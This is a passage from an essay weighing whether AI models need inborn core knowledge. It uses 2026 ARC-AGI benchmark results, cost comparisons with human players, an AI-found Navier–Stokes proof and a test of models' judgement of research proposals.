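With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. The model recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its notes, using a shorthand it had made up during the game. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for the mechanisms with those colour numbers.

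Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry based on a freely available language model, compressed to run on limited hardware. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using one graphics card for nine hours. The system tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. It did not train on the test games, so it learned them without changing any weights.

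### Core knowledge learned from people

Chollet had recommended writing core knowledge into models by hand, but nobody did this for the leading models. Their scores are strong evidence that a network can solve these problems without hand-written core knowledge. The models did, however, learn from enormous amounts of human writing and many pictures. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) raised the possibility that language models pick up core knowledge from such material. A novel, for example, is full of objects that stay where people left them and characters who act on their goals.

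A supporter of evolved modularity could therefore argue that the models acquired inborn human knowledge second-hand, from text that people wrote. This may be true, but it makes the argument against neural networks much weaker, because a network that can get core knowledge from text, which is plentiful, doesn't need to inherit it.

Networks that have never seen human text are a better test of whether the knowledge has to come from people. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes a small transformer that started from random weights and trained only on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

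People gave these models some help too. Vakde's network received each cell's position in a form that reflected the layout of the grids, so some knowledge of space was built in. People also designed the training puzzles, which covered every concept needed for the test. The networks that learned to recognise objects from a newborn chick's views were trained without such purpose-made examples, but recognising an object is much simpler than working out the rules of a game.

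The opposite approach is to build core knowledge in and leave out the neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) does this with a program that searches for short rules and uses hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

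So built-in knowledge can save much computing, and it can help a network that lacks it. This supports the modest claim that inborn knowledge makes learning more efficient. But the program on its own is far behind the best networks, which learned whatever core knowledge they have.

### How fair the comparison with people is

The best models and people now get similar results on these tests, but language models train on many thousands of times as many words as a person hears while growing up. A person can also take the tests at ARC Prize's test centre without ever having seen a similar game, whereas outsiders can't check how many similar games a company used to train its model. By Chollet's definition, a model could therefore match people's scores and still be much less intelligent.

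The models are also expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed. It estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the model's price also covers the company's hardware and profit, but they suggest that the brain is far more efficient.

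Some differences between the tests given to people and to models put the models at a disadvantage. People see the puzzles as coloured shapes, while a model usually gets rows of numbers and has to work out which cells are next to each other. The people tested also had years of experience with objects, pictures and probably video games, so their scores don't show how much of their ability was inborn. ARC limits what a solver needs to know, but it can't show whether that knowledge was inborn or learned.

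A closer test of inborn knowledge would compare young children with a network trained on roughly what a child sees and hears. If the network did much worse on new puzzles, the children's advantage might be innate, though it could also come from their ability to move around and handle things.

### From mathematics to open-ended judgement

ARC measures a narrow range of abilities, so we need evidence from other fields to judge how general these systems are. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof showed that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds, which solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. The mathematician Tristan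 Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI disputes this.

No one designed these agents around the brain's inborn systems, so their work is strong evidence that advanced reasoning doesn't require a brain-like design. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence. A proof is either correct or not, so a model can practise mathematics with reliable feedback, and a group of agents can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models do well mainly in fields with this kind of feedback, provided they have learned enough about the subject.

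Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. The estimate for people was 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that same month, scored below chance.

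This is one small test in a specialised field, and even people often disagreed with the expert choices. But the result fits the view that *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) presents of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. ARC Prize also does not call GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent, because the ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas.

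Inborn knowledge probably would not close this gap. Core knowledge concerns objects, agents, number and space, none of which helps much in choosing between two research proposals. People learn that kind of judgement over years of work, often from slow and unreliable feedback. Models may be weak at it because developers have not found a good way to train it, which would be a problem with how networks learn rather than a lack of inborn knowledge.
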